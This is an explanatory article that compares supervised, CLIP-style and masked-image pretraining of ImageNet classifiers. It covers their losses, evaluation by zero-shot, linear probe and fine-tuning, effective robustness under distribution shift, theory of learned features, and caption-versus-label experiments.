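# How pretraining data and objective shape the features of ImageNet classifiers: supervised, CLIP-style and masked-image pretraining compared

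## The three kinds of pretraining and how their classifiers are compared

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. The most common benchmark is ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, such as "payphone" and "rocking chair", and further photographs for testing. Most strong ImageNet classifiers are neural networks trained in two stages. Developers first pretrain the network on a broader task, often with a much larger collection of images, and then adapt it to the 1,000 classes.

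A pretrained network converts an image into a list of numbers, called its representation. A feature is a property of the image that the representation encodes, usually as a direction in the space of possible representations. Two classifiers with the same accuracy can depend on different features. For example, one may identify cows by their outline and another by the pasture behind them, which can lead to different answers for a photograph of a cow on a beach. Both the pretraining images and the loss, the quantity that training reduces, could shape these features. Supervised pretraining trains the network to predict human-assigned labels for images. CLIP-style pretraining, named after OpenAI's 2021 CLIP model, trains it to match images with their captions. Masked image modelling trains it to predict hidden parts of an image from the visible parts.

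Most of the networks follow one of two designs. A ResNet is a convolutional network, in which each layer slides the same small filters across the whole image, so a unit in an early layer responds only to a small neighbourhood. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches of 16 by 16. A linear map turns each patch into a vector, and the network adds a code for the patch's position and places one extra vector, the class token, at the start of the sequence. The sequence then passes through a stack of layers, each with several attention heads. For every patch, each head computes a set of weights over all the patches and mixes their vectors in those proportions. A small fully connected network then transforms each vector separately. The Base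 size (ViT-B) has 12 layers with 12 heads each and 86 million parameters; the Large size (ViT-L) has 24 layers with 16 heads each and 307 million. A vision transformer has to learn almost all spatial relations from its training data, and in 2020 it scored a few points below comparable ResNets when trained on ImageNet-1K alone without strong regularization.

### The three losses

In supervised pretraining the network outputs one score $z_k$ for each class $k$. The softmax function turns the $K$ scores into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the correct class $y$ receives:

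$$L_{\text{sup}} = -\log \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}$$

The loss approaches zero as the probability of the correct class approaches one. It does not depend directly on differences between images within a class. ImageNet-1K, for example, has a single class for all traffic and street signs. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), who introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, suspect that such labels encourage a network to discard the differences between signs. They suggest this may be why CLIP's features beat those of the best ImageNet model by 14.7 points on German traffic signs.

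CLIP has two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, and trains both from scratch. A training step takes a batch of $N$ images with their captions. The encoders turn each image and each caption into a vector of length one, and the cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ between image $i$ and caption $j$ is the product of their two vectors. Only the $N$ true pairs should have high similarity, and the remaining $N^2-N$ combinations should have low similarity. The loss is a cross-entropy in both directions:

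$$L_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right)$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for image $i$ among all captions in the batch, and the right-hand fraction is the probability of picking the right image for caption $i$. The temperature $\tau$, which the network learns along with its other weights, controls how much a difference in similarity changes these probabilities. At 0.07, where CLIP's training began, a caption whose similarity is 0.1 higher than another's is about four times as probable. At 0.01, the lowest value Radford and colleagues allowed, it is about 22,000 times as probable.

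CLIP trains on batches of 32,768 image-text pairs, so each step is in effect a new classification problem with 32,768 classes, each with one image and a text description. The contrastive loss is therefore similar to the supervised loss and differs mainly in where the classes come from. OpenAI chose the contrastive loss for its efficiency. A network that predicted the caption word by word reached a given ImageNet accuracy three times more slowly than one that predicted only which words occur, and the contrastive loss was four times faster again.

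Masked image modelling needs neither labels nor captions. Training hides a set $M$ of patches and asks for a prediction at each hidden position. In the masked autoencoder, or MAE, of He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, the target is the pixels $x_i$ of the hidden patch, and the loss is the mean squared error of the prediction $\hat{x}_i$:

$$L_{\text{MAE}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M} \lVert \hat{x}_i - x_i \rVert^2$$

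MAE hides 75% of the patches. The encoder processes only the visible quarter, and a small decoder, which is discarded after pretraining, fills in the rest. Hiding so many patches matters because neighbouring patches are so similar that a network could fill small gaps by extending lines and textures.

BEiT, which came out a few months before MAE, has a different target. Bao, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *BEiT*, pass the whole image through a separate, ready-made network, a tokenizer, which assigns to each patch one of 8,192 discrete codes. BEiT hides about 40% of the patches, in blocks, and learns to predict their codes $z_i$ from the corrupted image $\tilde{x}$, with the loss

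$$L_{\text{BEiT}} = -\sum_{i\in M} \log p(z_i \mid \tilde{x})$$

which is again a cross-entropy, now over codes. Bao and colleagues argue that pixel targets waste the network's capacity on fine detail and short-range dependencies, and BEiT did lose 1.8 points of accuracy when they replaced the codes with pixels. He and colleagues could not confirm that pixels are worse in general. In their design, codes and contrast-normalized pixels gave ViT-L fine-tuned accuracies of 85.3% and 85.4%. One plausible reason for the discrepancy is the decoder. BEiT has none, as *Teaching Matters* (2022) points out, so its own last layers have to do the reconstruction. In MAE a separate module can take over that work.

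A third target is the output of another trained network. *EVA-02* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) hides 40% of the patches and trains the network to predict, at the hidden positions, the features that EVA-CLIP, a CLIP-style image encoder with one billion parameters, computes from the image. The loss is the negative cosine similarity between the predicted features and EVA-CLIP's. EVA-02 receives no captions at this stage, but EVA-CLIP was trained to match images with captions, and it learned in turn from OpenAI's CLIP, according to *EVA* (2022), the paper that describes it. EVA-02's training procedure is therefore masked image modelling, but much of what it learns may come indirectly from image-text training, so a robust EVA-02 would be poor evidence that masking produces robustness.

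Several experiments use self-distillation as their image-only comparison, most often DINO, which Caron, Touvron and colleagues introduced in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021). Two networks of the same design, a student and a teacher, receive different random crops of one image. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's output, and the teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) also interprets DINO as distillation from an averaged teacher. DINO uses neither captions nor labels, so a property it shares with CLIP cannot require language.

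### The pretraining images

ImageNet-1K is a subset of ImageNet-21K, which holds 14,197,122 images in 21,841 classes. The classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a tree of broader and narrower meanings. Each image has one label, but the classes overlap, unlike the 1,000 in ImageNet-1K. *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses* (Ridnik, Noy and colleagues, 2021) shows two photographs of cows, one labeled "cow" and the other "animal". Plain cross-entropy loss penalizes a network that answers "cow" for the second. Ridnik and colleagues dropped all classes with fewer than 500 images, which left 12,358,688 images in 11,221 classes, and gave each of the 11 levels of the tree its own softmax. "ImageNet-21K pretraining" can therefore refer to different sets of classes and different losses. Pretraining on the full collection also uses the ImageNet-1K images.

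Caption datasets are collected from the web without hand labeling. YFCC100M contains 100 million photographs from Flickr, many of which have a camera's file name as their title. Radford and colleagues kept the photographs with a title or description in English prose, about 15 million, to form YFCC-15M. This subset is convenient for controlled experiments because it is about as large as ImageNet-21K and much of ImageNet also came from Flickr.

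OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs that it has not released. Radford and colleagues searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. The queries were words that occur at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, common two-word phrases, titles of frequently searched articles, and every WordNet entry not already on the list. CLIP's training used no ImageNet labels, but ImageNet's class names also come from WordNet, so the search covered them.

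LAION-400M and LAION-2B are open collections of roughly 400 million and two billion web images paired with text. The compilers of LAION-400M filtered it with a CLIP model, so an earlier CLIP influenced which pairs later networks learn from. DataComp is another image-text collection for CLIP-style training. *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) lists released CLIP-style models for all of these collections, so researchers can vary the images while keeping the loss the same.

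Most released models differ in images and loss at once, as a few well-known ones show:

| Model | Pretraining images | Training target | Other data behind the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 (2020) | ImageNet-21K, 14 million | human labels | none |
| CLIP (2021) | 400 million from the web | matching caption | none |
| DINO (2021) | ImageNet-1K, 1.28 million | output of an averaged copy of the network | none |
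| BEiT (2021) | ImageNet-1K, 1.28 million | discrete codes | 250 million images for the tokenizer |
| MAE (2021) | ImageNet-1K, 1.28 million | pixels | none |
| EVA-02-L (2023) | 38 million from public datasets | features of EVA-CLIP | image-text pairs for EVA-CLIP and for OpenAI's CLIP |

CLIP was trained on about 300 times as many images as MAE, from different sources and paired with text, so any difference between their features could just as easily come from the data as from the loss. Even BEiT and MAE, which use the same training images, differ in data because BEiT's tokenizer was trained on 250 million other images. Matched comparisons avoid this problem by using models that differ in only one factor. These experiments are often small because they require training every model from scratch, and a result at 15 million images may not hold at 400 million.

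The strongest version of EVA-02-L combines all three kinds of pretraining. It starts with masked modelling on CLIP features, continues with supervised training on ImageNet-21K labels and ends with fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K, where Fang and colleagues report 90.0% accuracy. Without the ImageNet-21K labels the model reaches 89.6%, so the labels add little to the accuracy. They may still change the features, which we can't determine from accuracy alone.

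### Zero-shot, linear-probed and fine-tuned classifiers

A network pretrained with the 1,000 ImageNet classes as labels already sorts images into those classes. There are three common ways to make other pretrained networks do so.

Zero-shot classification uses no ImageNet training. The text encoder converts a sentence such as "a photo of a payphone" into a vector for each class, and the classifier picks the class whose vector is most similar to that of the image:

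$$\text{score}_k(x) = \frac{1}{\tau}\cos\big(f(x),\, g(t_k)\big)$$

where $f$ is the image encoder, $g$ the text encoder and $t_k$ the sentence for class $k$. The vectors $g(t_k)$ act as the weights of a linear classifier that the text encoder writes. The wording makes a difference. For CLIP, the phrase "a photo of a" raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points over the bare class name, and averaging over 80 such phrases added another 3.5. Zero-shot classification requires a text encoder with a shared space for images and text, so MAE, BEiT and DINO do not offer it.

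In linear probing, researchers freeze the pretrained network and train only a linear classifier on its output, using the labelled ImageNet images. This training sets how the classifier weights the network's features but leaves the features unchanged. Fine-tuning can change the features because researchers continue training all the weights, usually after replacing the pretraining head with a new linear layer.

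The choice affects accuracy a great deal, and not by the same amount for every kind of pretraining:

| Network | Zero-shot | Linear-probed | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels (2021) | 76.2% | 85.4% | – |
| EVA-CLIP (2022) | 78.5% | 86.5% | 89.4% |
| MAE, ViT-L/16, pixel targets (2021) | not possible | 73.5% | 84.9% |

Fine-tuning scores 2.9 points higher than linear probing for EVA-CLIP and 11.4 points higher for MAE. Fine-tuning only the last of MAE's 24 layers gave He and colleagues most of that gain, bringing accuracy to 81.0%. They conclude that MAE's features are strong but not linearly separable, meaning that a weighted sum of them is not enough to tell the classes apart. The choice of evaluation can also change which model ranks higher. MoCo v3, an image-only contrastive method, beat MAE under linear probing but lost to it when one or more layers were fine-tuned.

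Radford and colleagues prefer linear probes because fine-tuning can correct the failures of pretraining and so hide them. Kaiming He and colleagues object that a linear probe misses useful features that need a non-linear step to become usable. Both points are sound, but they concern different questions. A linear probe shows how well a linear classifier can use the pretrained features, while someone deploying a fine-tuned classifier needs to know which features it relies on, including any it learned during fine-tuning.

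Published comparisons do not always distinguish the three. Google's ViT-L/16, pretrained with supervision on ImageNet-21K, scores 85.3% after fine-tuning, while CLIP scores 85.4% with a linear probe. These similar scores do not establish a tie between supervised and CLIP-style pretraining, because the models also differ in images, loss and resolution as well as in how they were evaluated. File names can also mislead, since BEiT's developers released its weights both before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet labels. *Teaching Matters* had to use the earlier weights to study the effect of masked modelling alone.

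### Shifted test sets and effective robustness

ImageNet's own test images resemble its training images closely, so a classifier that relies on backgrounds or other accidental cues may still score well on them. A distribution shift is a systematic difference between training and test images, and five test sets with such shifts recur throughout the literature:

- ImageNet-V2 repeats the original collection procedure with new photographs.
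- ImageNet-R has renditions, such as art and patterns, of 200 ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet-Sketch consists of black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet-A contains unmodified photographs, from 200 classes, that a ResNet-50 misclassified.
- ObjectNet shows everyday objects against random backgrounds, rotated and from unusual viewpoints; 113 of its classes overlap with ImageNet.

Raw accuracy on these sets is a poor measure of robustness, because models that do better on ImageNet generally do better on the shifted sets too. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compare a model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% under shift with one that scores 90% and 76%. The second model scores one point higher on the shifted images, but its accuracy drops 14 points under shift, while the first model's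 drops only five.

Their solution is effective robustness, the accuracy under shift beyond what a model's ImageNet accuracy would lead one to expect:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

The baseline function $\beta$ comes from 78 models trained on ImageNet-1K without any measure to improve robustness. Taori and colleagues apply the logit function, $\log\frac{x}{1-x}$, to each model's accuracy on ImageNet and on the shifted set, then fit a straight line to the results. On ImageNet-V2, the 78 models lie almost exactly on this line. When a shifted set covers only some of the 1,000 classes, the formula uses ImageNet accuracy on those classes alone.

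Suppose ImageNet-trained models with 75% accuracy on ImageNet typically score 63% on ImageNet-V2, so $\beta(0.75)=0.63$. A new model with 75% on ImageNet and 69% on ImageNet-V2 then has an effective robustness of $69-63=6$ points. These numbers are close to the real ones. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) put the usual drop on ImageNet-V2 at 12 points for ImageNet models and 6 points for OpenAI's zero-shot CLIP models. People show no comparable drop, so ImageNet-V2 is not simply harder. An effective robustness of 6 points was also high compared with models before CLIP. In the 2020 survey, the accurate models that Taori and colleagues single out as outliers on shifts of this kind were 1 to 2 points above the line, and all had trained on far more data than ImageNet-1K.

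ImageNet-A consists of images chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. Models up to the accuracy of a ResNet-50 therefore score near chance on it, and accuracy climbs steeply for better models. A single straight line does not fit these results, so ImageNet-A needs separate treatment, and Fang and colleagues leave it out of some of their plots.

A classifier can have high effective robustness and still perform poorly. Models trained to withstand small malicious changes to pixels were 6.7 points above the baseline on one test of neighbouring video frames. Yet on average they classified the shifted frames less accurately than the same networks without that training, by 8.5 points for ResNet-50s. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted data that an intervention causes. Fang and colleagues found that some wordings of CLIP's prompts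 raised effective robustness only because they lowered accuracy, and that mixing CLIP's predictions with random guesses had the same effect. Comparisons are safest between models of similar ImageNet accuracy.

The kind of classifier also matters. When Radford and colleagues replaced CLIP's zero-shot classifier with a linear probe, ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, but average accuracy on seven natural distribution shifts fell slightly and most of the effective robustness disappeared. The image encoder was the same in both cases, so a low score can reflect how a classifier weights its features rather than a lack of suitable ones.

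Some papers report a simpler ratio, shifted accuracy divided by ImageNet accuracy, which in the worked example is 92% for the new model and 84% for the baseline. Crabbé and colleagues computed both measures for their CLIP-style and supervised models and found that they ranked the models similarly, though they note that the advantage of CLIP models depends on using ImageNet as the reference dataset. Neither measure identifies the visual cues behind a correct answer, so researchers study those cues with altered images and scores such as shape bias.

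## What theory predicts about the features each loss favours

A small invented example shows how the training images alone can decide which cue a classifier relies on.

Suppose a classifier has to tell cats from elephants, which are equally common, and reads only two cues. In the training images, shape points to the right animal 90% of the time and texture 95% of the time, and within each class the two cues err independently. Let $s$ and $t$ stand for the shape and texture cues, with $+1$ for cat and $-1$ for elephant. Cross-entropy reaches its minimum when the classifier outputs the true probability of each animal given the cues. The log-odds of that probability are a weighted sum:

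$$\ln\frac{P(\text{cat}\mid s,t)}{P(\text{elephant}\mid s,t)} = w_s s + w_t t,\qquad w_s=\ln\frac{0.90}{0.10}=\ln 9=2.20,\qquad w_t=\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}=\ln 19=2.94$$

If an image has the shape of a cat and the texture of an elephant, texture outweighs shape and the classifier predicts "elephant" with a probability of 68%. If the training images were more varied, with drawings and toys among them, so that texture indicated the correct class only 60% of the time, texture's weight would fall to $\ln 1.5 = 0.41$. The classifier would then predict "cat" for the same image with a probability of 86%, even though the loss is the same. On sketches in which texture carries no information, the classifier that follows texture would be right half the time, and the one that follows shape would be right 90% of the time.

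The example assumes unlimited training images and a classifier that extracts both cues perfectly. A real network has to learn to extract each cue, and the loss affects which cues it learns. Masked image modelling uses no class labels, so how well a cue predicts the class cannot directly determine whether the network learns it.

### Reconstruction and pixel variance

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, argue that reconstruction favours features that explain a lot of pixel variance, whether or not they identify the class. Their analysis starts with a linear autoencoder, which compresses an image to $K$ numbers and rebuilds the pixels from them. With squared error, the best $K$ numbers are the image's coordinates along the $K$ directions of greatest variance in pixel space, as in principal component analysis (PCA).

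Suppose the cue that identifies the class carries 1% of the pixel variance and background brightness carries 30%. Leaving out either one adds its share of the variance to the reconstruction error, so an autoencoder that can encode only one encodes the brightness. An autoencoder that can encode both still learns the brightness first. In the simplest linear model, the error along a direction shrinks at a rate proportional to the variance along that direction, so the cue takes 30 times as many training steps as the brightness.

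To find out where real images carry class information, Balestriero and LeCun trained a supervised ResNet on filtered images from TinyImagenet, a small version of ImageNet. The network reached 45% accuracy when the images kept only the highest-variance directions, which explained 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% when they kept only the lowest-variance directions, which explained 20%. Reconstruction and classification need much the same directions for images without backgrounds, but the overlap shrinks with realistic backgrounds, higher resolution and finer classes.

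These networks learned from labels, so the experiment shows where the class information is, not what a masked autoencoder learns. Balestriero and LeCun also trained deep autoencoders without masking, and these reproduced the high-variance part of the images first. Their linear analysis matches a deep autoencoder exactly only at the start of training, or throughout training if the decoder is linear. MAE's decoder is nonlinear. Limited capacity is also less of a problem for MAE than for a narrow autoencoder, because ViT-L uses 1,024 numbers to describe a 16-by-16-pixel patch, which has 768 colour values. The argument that useful features are learned late therefore applies to MAE better than the argument that they are never learned.

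Masking also changes what the network gains from a feature. In their linear theory, Balestriero and LeCun found that masking can bring reconstruction closer to classification, though the best patch size varied between datasets and masking sometimes did harm. Adding Gaussian noise to the pixels had no effect at all. Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, give a reason for the benefit of masking. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the pixels, $r$ the direction that a linear autoencoder keeps, and $\rho$ the share of pixels that the mask hides. To leading order, keeping $r$ lowers the loss in proportion to

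$$\text{unmasked: } r^\top \Sigma\, r \qquad\qquad \text{masked: } \rho(1-\rho)\, r^\top(\Sigma-\operatorname{diag}\Sigma)\, r$$

Masking removes the diagonal of $\Sigma$, which holds each pixel's own variance, because a hidden pixel cannot help to predict itself. This leaves only the correlations between pixels. In an example with three pixels, two share a signal of variance 1 and the third has independent noise of variance 5. Without masking, the noise contributes 5 and the shared signal contributes 2, so the autoencoder keeps the noise. With 75% masking, the noise contributes nothing and the shared signal contributes 0.19.

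Medina Moreira and colleagues prove that a linear masked autoencoder can recover a shared feature that PCA misses. The proof holds for any fixed ratio of images to pixels, however large, but requires the noise to be sufficiently uneven across pixels. They calculate that masking has no advantage when all pixels are equally noisy. Their result weakens the variance argument against MAE, but it covers only nuisances that are independent from pixel to pixel. One patch of the grass behind a cow is a good predictor of the next, so a masked autoencoder still benefits from learning the grass.

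Other theoretical work is more favourable to masking. *A Survey on Masked Autoencoder for Self-supervised Learning in Vision and Beyond* (2022) describes an analysis of convolutional autoencoders with one or two layers. In this setting, MAE captures every class-relevant pattern in the pretraining images, including several independent ones in the same image, and so provably beats supervised pretraining on later tasks. These networks are much simpler than a vision transformer, but the result shows that the ranking of the losses depends on the assumed structure of the images.

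### Masking and contrast as alignment of views

A high linear-probe accuracy requires images of the same class to have similar features, and pixel reconstruction does not ask for this directly. Zhang, Wang and Wang (2022), in *How Mask Matters*, show how it could arise anyway. The mask splits an image into a visible view $x_1$ and a hidden view $x_2$, and MAE has to make its output for $x_1$ match $x_2$. If another visible view $x_1^+$ has the same hidden view, the network has to produce the same output for both. Write $h$ for the encoder and decoder together. Zhang and colleagues prove that

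$$L_{\text{MAE}} \;\ge\; -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(x_1)^\top h(x_1^+)\big]-\varepsilon+\text{const}$$

A low reconstruction loss implies that two masked images with identical hidden patches have similar outputs, as they would after contrastive training. The proof assumes that any reasonable decoder can be paired with an encoder so that together they reproduce their input with an error of at most $\varepsilon$. Extending the result from the decoder's output to the encoder's features requires the further assumption that the decoder neither stretches nor shrinks distances too much. Two photographs almost never have identical hidden patches, so in practice the argument depends on near matches, such as the tyres of two different cars.

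The share of hidden patches determines how often such matches occur. If the mask hides little, the visible views remain too different to match, and if it hides almost everything, a car becomes hard to tell from other objects. Zhang and colleagues compared raw patches from the small images of CIFAR-10 and found that images of the same class were closest, relative to images of other classes, when the mask hid 70%, which is near the 75% that MAE hides. In *Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models*, Kong, Ma and colleagues (2023) model images as arising from layers of hidden causes. They similarly derive that the mask ratio and patch size determine which causes MAE recovers, and so how abstract its features are.

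Unlike MAE, contrastive methods also push the features of unrelated images apart. Zhang and colleagues found that MAE's features became concentrated in fewer dimensions during training. Adding a loss term that separated the features of different images raised linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet-1K from 55.4% to 58.5% for ViT-B and from 62.2% to 65.8% for ViT-L. Fine-tuned accuracy changed by only 0.1 points. The added term evidently made class information easier for a linear classifier to use, but fine-tuning made up for its absence.

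*A Theoretical Framework for Masked Pretraining (MPT)*, by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), extends the analysis to masked models with discrete targets, such as BEiT. It also relaxes the assumption about the decoder by letting the error $\varepsilon$ depend on the particular decoder. The error need not be small for every decoder, so the bound may be loose for some networks.

For contrastive learning itself, HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, describe the learned features more exactly. They imagine a graph whose nodes are all possible augmented views of all possible images, where augmentation means random cropping, blurring and colour changes. An edge joins two views that could come from the same photograph. Training minimizes

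$$L(f) = -2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)^\top f(x^-))^2\big]$$

where $x$ and $x^+$ are views of one image and $x^-$ is an independently drawn view. Up to a linear transformation, the best features are the leading eigenvectors of the graph's normalized adjacency matrix. Spectral clustering, a standard method for dividing a graph into weakly connected groups, uses the same eigenvectors. Two very different French bulldogs can end up with similar features if a chain of intermediate bulldogs connects them.

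HaoChen and colleagues prove that a linear probe on these features has a small error under two main assumptions: few edges run between classes, and the network has more output dimensions than the graph has separate clusters. Backgrounds make the first assumption questionable. A crop that shows only grass could come from a photograph of a cow or a sheep, and every such crop connects the two classes. The theorem is also specific to this loss, which differs from CLIP's and DINO's.

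In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compare the losses within one linear model. They use "joint embedding" for methods that match the features of two views, including contrastive learning and self-distillation. Images in the model have useful components and irrelevant ones, which are independent of the class. Augmentation adds random variation to the irrelevant components, with a strength $\alpha$ relative to their natural variation.

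In the simplest case, where the augmentation leaves the useful components alone, their formula for reconstruction with unlimited images reduces to

$$\alpha^2 > \frac{\text{variance of the irrelevant component}}{\text{variance of the useful component}} - 1$$

For the cue with 1% of the variance and the background with 30%, $\alpha^2$ must exceed 29. For joint embedding, any $\alpha$ above zero is enough, because the loss puts all features on the same scale and favours those that the augmentation disturbs least. If the augmentation also disturbs the useful cue, joint embedding needs a larger $\alpha$, and reconstruction can be the better choice when the irrelevant variation is small. Given enough labelled images, supervised learning doesn't need a matching augmentation, because variation unrelated to the class averages out. However, it can still rely on a background that predicts the class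 in the training images.

Van Assel and colleagues also tested linear-probed networks on photographs with pixelation, noise and blur. Between the mildest and most severe levels, MAE lost 25.1% of its accuracy on average, while the joint-embedding methods DINO and BYOL lost 10.5% and 12.4%. These results agree with the theory, but the networks also differ in their augmentations, and BYOL uses a ResNet.

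### Captions and spurious cues

CLIP-style pretraining pairs an image with a caption instead of a second crop, so the content of the captions affects which features the image encoder learns. *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses this to explain why a zero-shot classifier might resist spurious cues, which predict the class in the training images but not in general.

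The first model Xue and colleagues study has a core feature, such as the appearance of a cow, and a spurious one, such as grass. Cows vary a lot, grass varies little, and nearly all training cows stand on grass, so supervised learning relies mostly on the grass. A theorem they take from earlier work by Sagawa and colleagues limits its accuracy to two thirds once grass no longer predicts the class, and to one third on images where grass points to the wrong class.

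For contrastive training, Xue and colleagues assume linear encoders and a simplified linear loss. The similarity between an image and a class prompt then depends on how strongly each image feature covaries with each caption feature in the training data. The core feature (the cow) gets a weight of $1+\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is its variance within a class. The spurious feature (the grass) gets $2p-1$, where $p$ is the share of training images in which it agrees with the class. With $\sigma^2=1$ and $p=0.99$, the weights are 2 and 0.98. Variation among cows makes the core feature harder to learn in supervised training, but increases its weight in contrastive training. For $\sigma^2=1$, the zero-shot classifier reaches at least 81% accuracy when grass is uninformative, close to the 85% maximum for any classifier, and 69% on images where grass is misleading.

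The captions have to describe the variation. If they say only "cow", accuracy on the misleading images falls to about chance. The supervised comparison also depends on a spurious cue that is almost perfectly reliable and varies much less than the core feature, so the theorem does not apply to every background or texture.

Their second model concerns details that appear in images of other classes. If all photographs labelled "tree" show green leaves, a supervised network may treat green as part of being a tree. A CLIP-style network can learn from a caption of a wolf in front of bare trees that trees are not always green. With a spurious feature ten times as strong as the core feature, and other features at a third of their usual strength, supervised accuracy is at most 60%, while zero-shot accuracy can reach 100%. But for these values the formula requires more than 3,500 classes and captions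 that mention enough of the background.

Later work supports part of this account. *From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP is more robust to spurious visual correlations than linear classifiers, but much worse with ambiguous class names, such as "crane", and with text that appears in the image. Xue and colleagues' model does not cover these failures. *SAGE* (2025) describes how CLIP can come to associate the phrase "a photo of a landbird" with land when the caption leaves out the background and most images with that caption show land. *Multi-modal contrastive learning adapts to intrinsic dimensions of shared latent variables* (2025) extends the theory of image-text training beyond linear encoders, but does not establish that web captions are rich enough.

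### Testable predictions

Several of these results lead to predictions that could fail in an experiment:

- With the loss fixed, training images in which texture predicts the class less reliably should make a supervised classifier rely more on shape.
- With the images fixed, replacing labels by detailed captions should raise the effective robustness of a zero-shot classifier. Replacing the captions by class names should remove the gain, and so should a linear probe, because it reintroduces supervised learning.
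- MAE's linear-probe accuracy should keep improving long after its reconstructions look good, and should suffer more from strong pixel corruption than that of joint-embedding methods.
- Changing the augmentations of a contrastive method should change which features it keeps, even if the images stay the same.

The prediction about captions is the most contested. Fang and colleagues attribute CLIP's robustness almost entirely to its training images, while Xue and colleagues argue that the loss and the captions also contribute. The test Xue's group ran with real captions cannot settle this. They trained small networks on top of frozen, pretrained encoders, and the contrastive versions were less accurate than the others on ordinary ImageNet images, so both kinds had similar accuracy under distribution shift.

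None of the models predicts whether masked image modelling favours shape or texture. Van Assel and colleagues suggest that pixel reconstruction favours textures and local detail, but this does not follow from the variance argument, because most of the pixel variance in photographs comes from large, smooth areas of light and colour, and fine texture contributes little. The argument also does not apply directly to EVA-02, which reconstructs CLIP-style features instead of pixels. *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (2026) notes that existing theories of MAE do not examine the learned representations behind its classification accuracy.

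The guarantees also apply only to linear probes or zero-shot classification, not to fine-tuned classifiers. A separate theory of feature distortion describes how fine-tuning changes the features.

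## Training runs that keep the images and change the loss

OpenAI's CLIP models differ from ordinary ImageNet classifiers in several ways at once, and any of them could explain their robustness. In 2022, Fang and colleagues tested five candidate causes:

- the number of training images;
- the distribution of the images, meaning what they show and in what proportions;
- the captions used in training;
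- the text prompts that define the zero-shot classifier;
- the contrastive loss.

Radford and colleagues had already varied the architecture and size of CLIP's networks without affecting its robustness. Earlier experiments by Taori and colleagues also ruled out the number of images as an explanation. They found that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy on ordinary and shifted images together, so adding more images of the same kind raises accuracy but not effective robustness.

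### Captions and labels for the same photographs

To separate the effect of captions from that of images, Fang and colleagues needed photographs with both a class label and text written by the person who posted them. ImageNet-1K does not include such text, but many of its photographs come from Flickr, and a 2011 release of the full ImageNet lists the web address of every image. The group kept the Flickr addresses that belonged to the 1,000 classes, which left 642,147 images, and then removed images outside the ImageNet-1K training set and texts that contained profanity. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 photographs, about 36% of the training set, each with its Flickr title, description and tags. One photograph labelled "payphone", for example, has the title "A Phone Call at Night". The median text is 17 words long, and 94% of the texts contain the class name.

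Fang and colleagues trained two networks from random weights on the same photographs. One was a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder, trained on the photographs and their texts. The other used the same encoder architecture with a linear layer on top, and was trained on the photographs and their labels. The CLIP model reached 31.5% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, and the label-trained network reached 48.7%. The loss may not account for the whole gap, because the networks also had different optimizers and the label-trained one went through the images 90 times instead of 32.

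Two networks with such different accuracies are hard to compare for robustness. Fang and colleagues therefore also trained networks on smaller shares of ImageNet-Captions, so that each kind of training produced a series of accuracies. If captions improved robustness, the caption-trained networks would form a line above the others. Here is the best caption-trained network between the two label-trained networks closest to it in ImageNet accuracy:

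| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, 30% of the images | 29.3% | 23.1% | 10.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| Captions, all images | 31.5% | 24.0% | 10.9% | 2.7% | 9.1% |
| Labels, 40% of the images | 33.8% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 4.7% | 7.9% |

The caption-trained network scores between its two neighbours on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R, below both on sketches and above both on ObjectNet. Fang and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of network follow roughly the same trend, and that neither is nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP.

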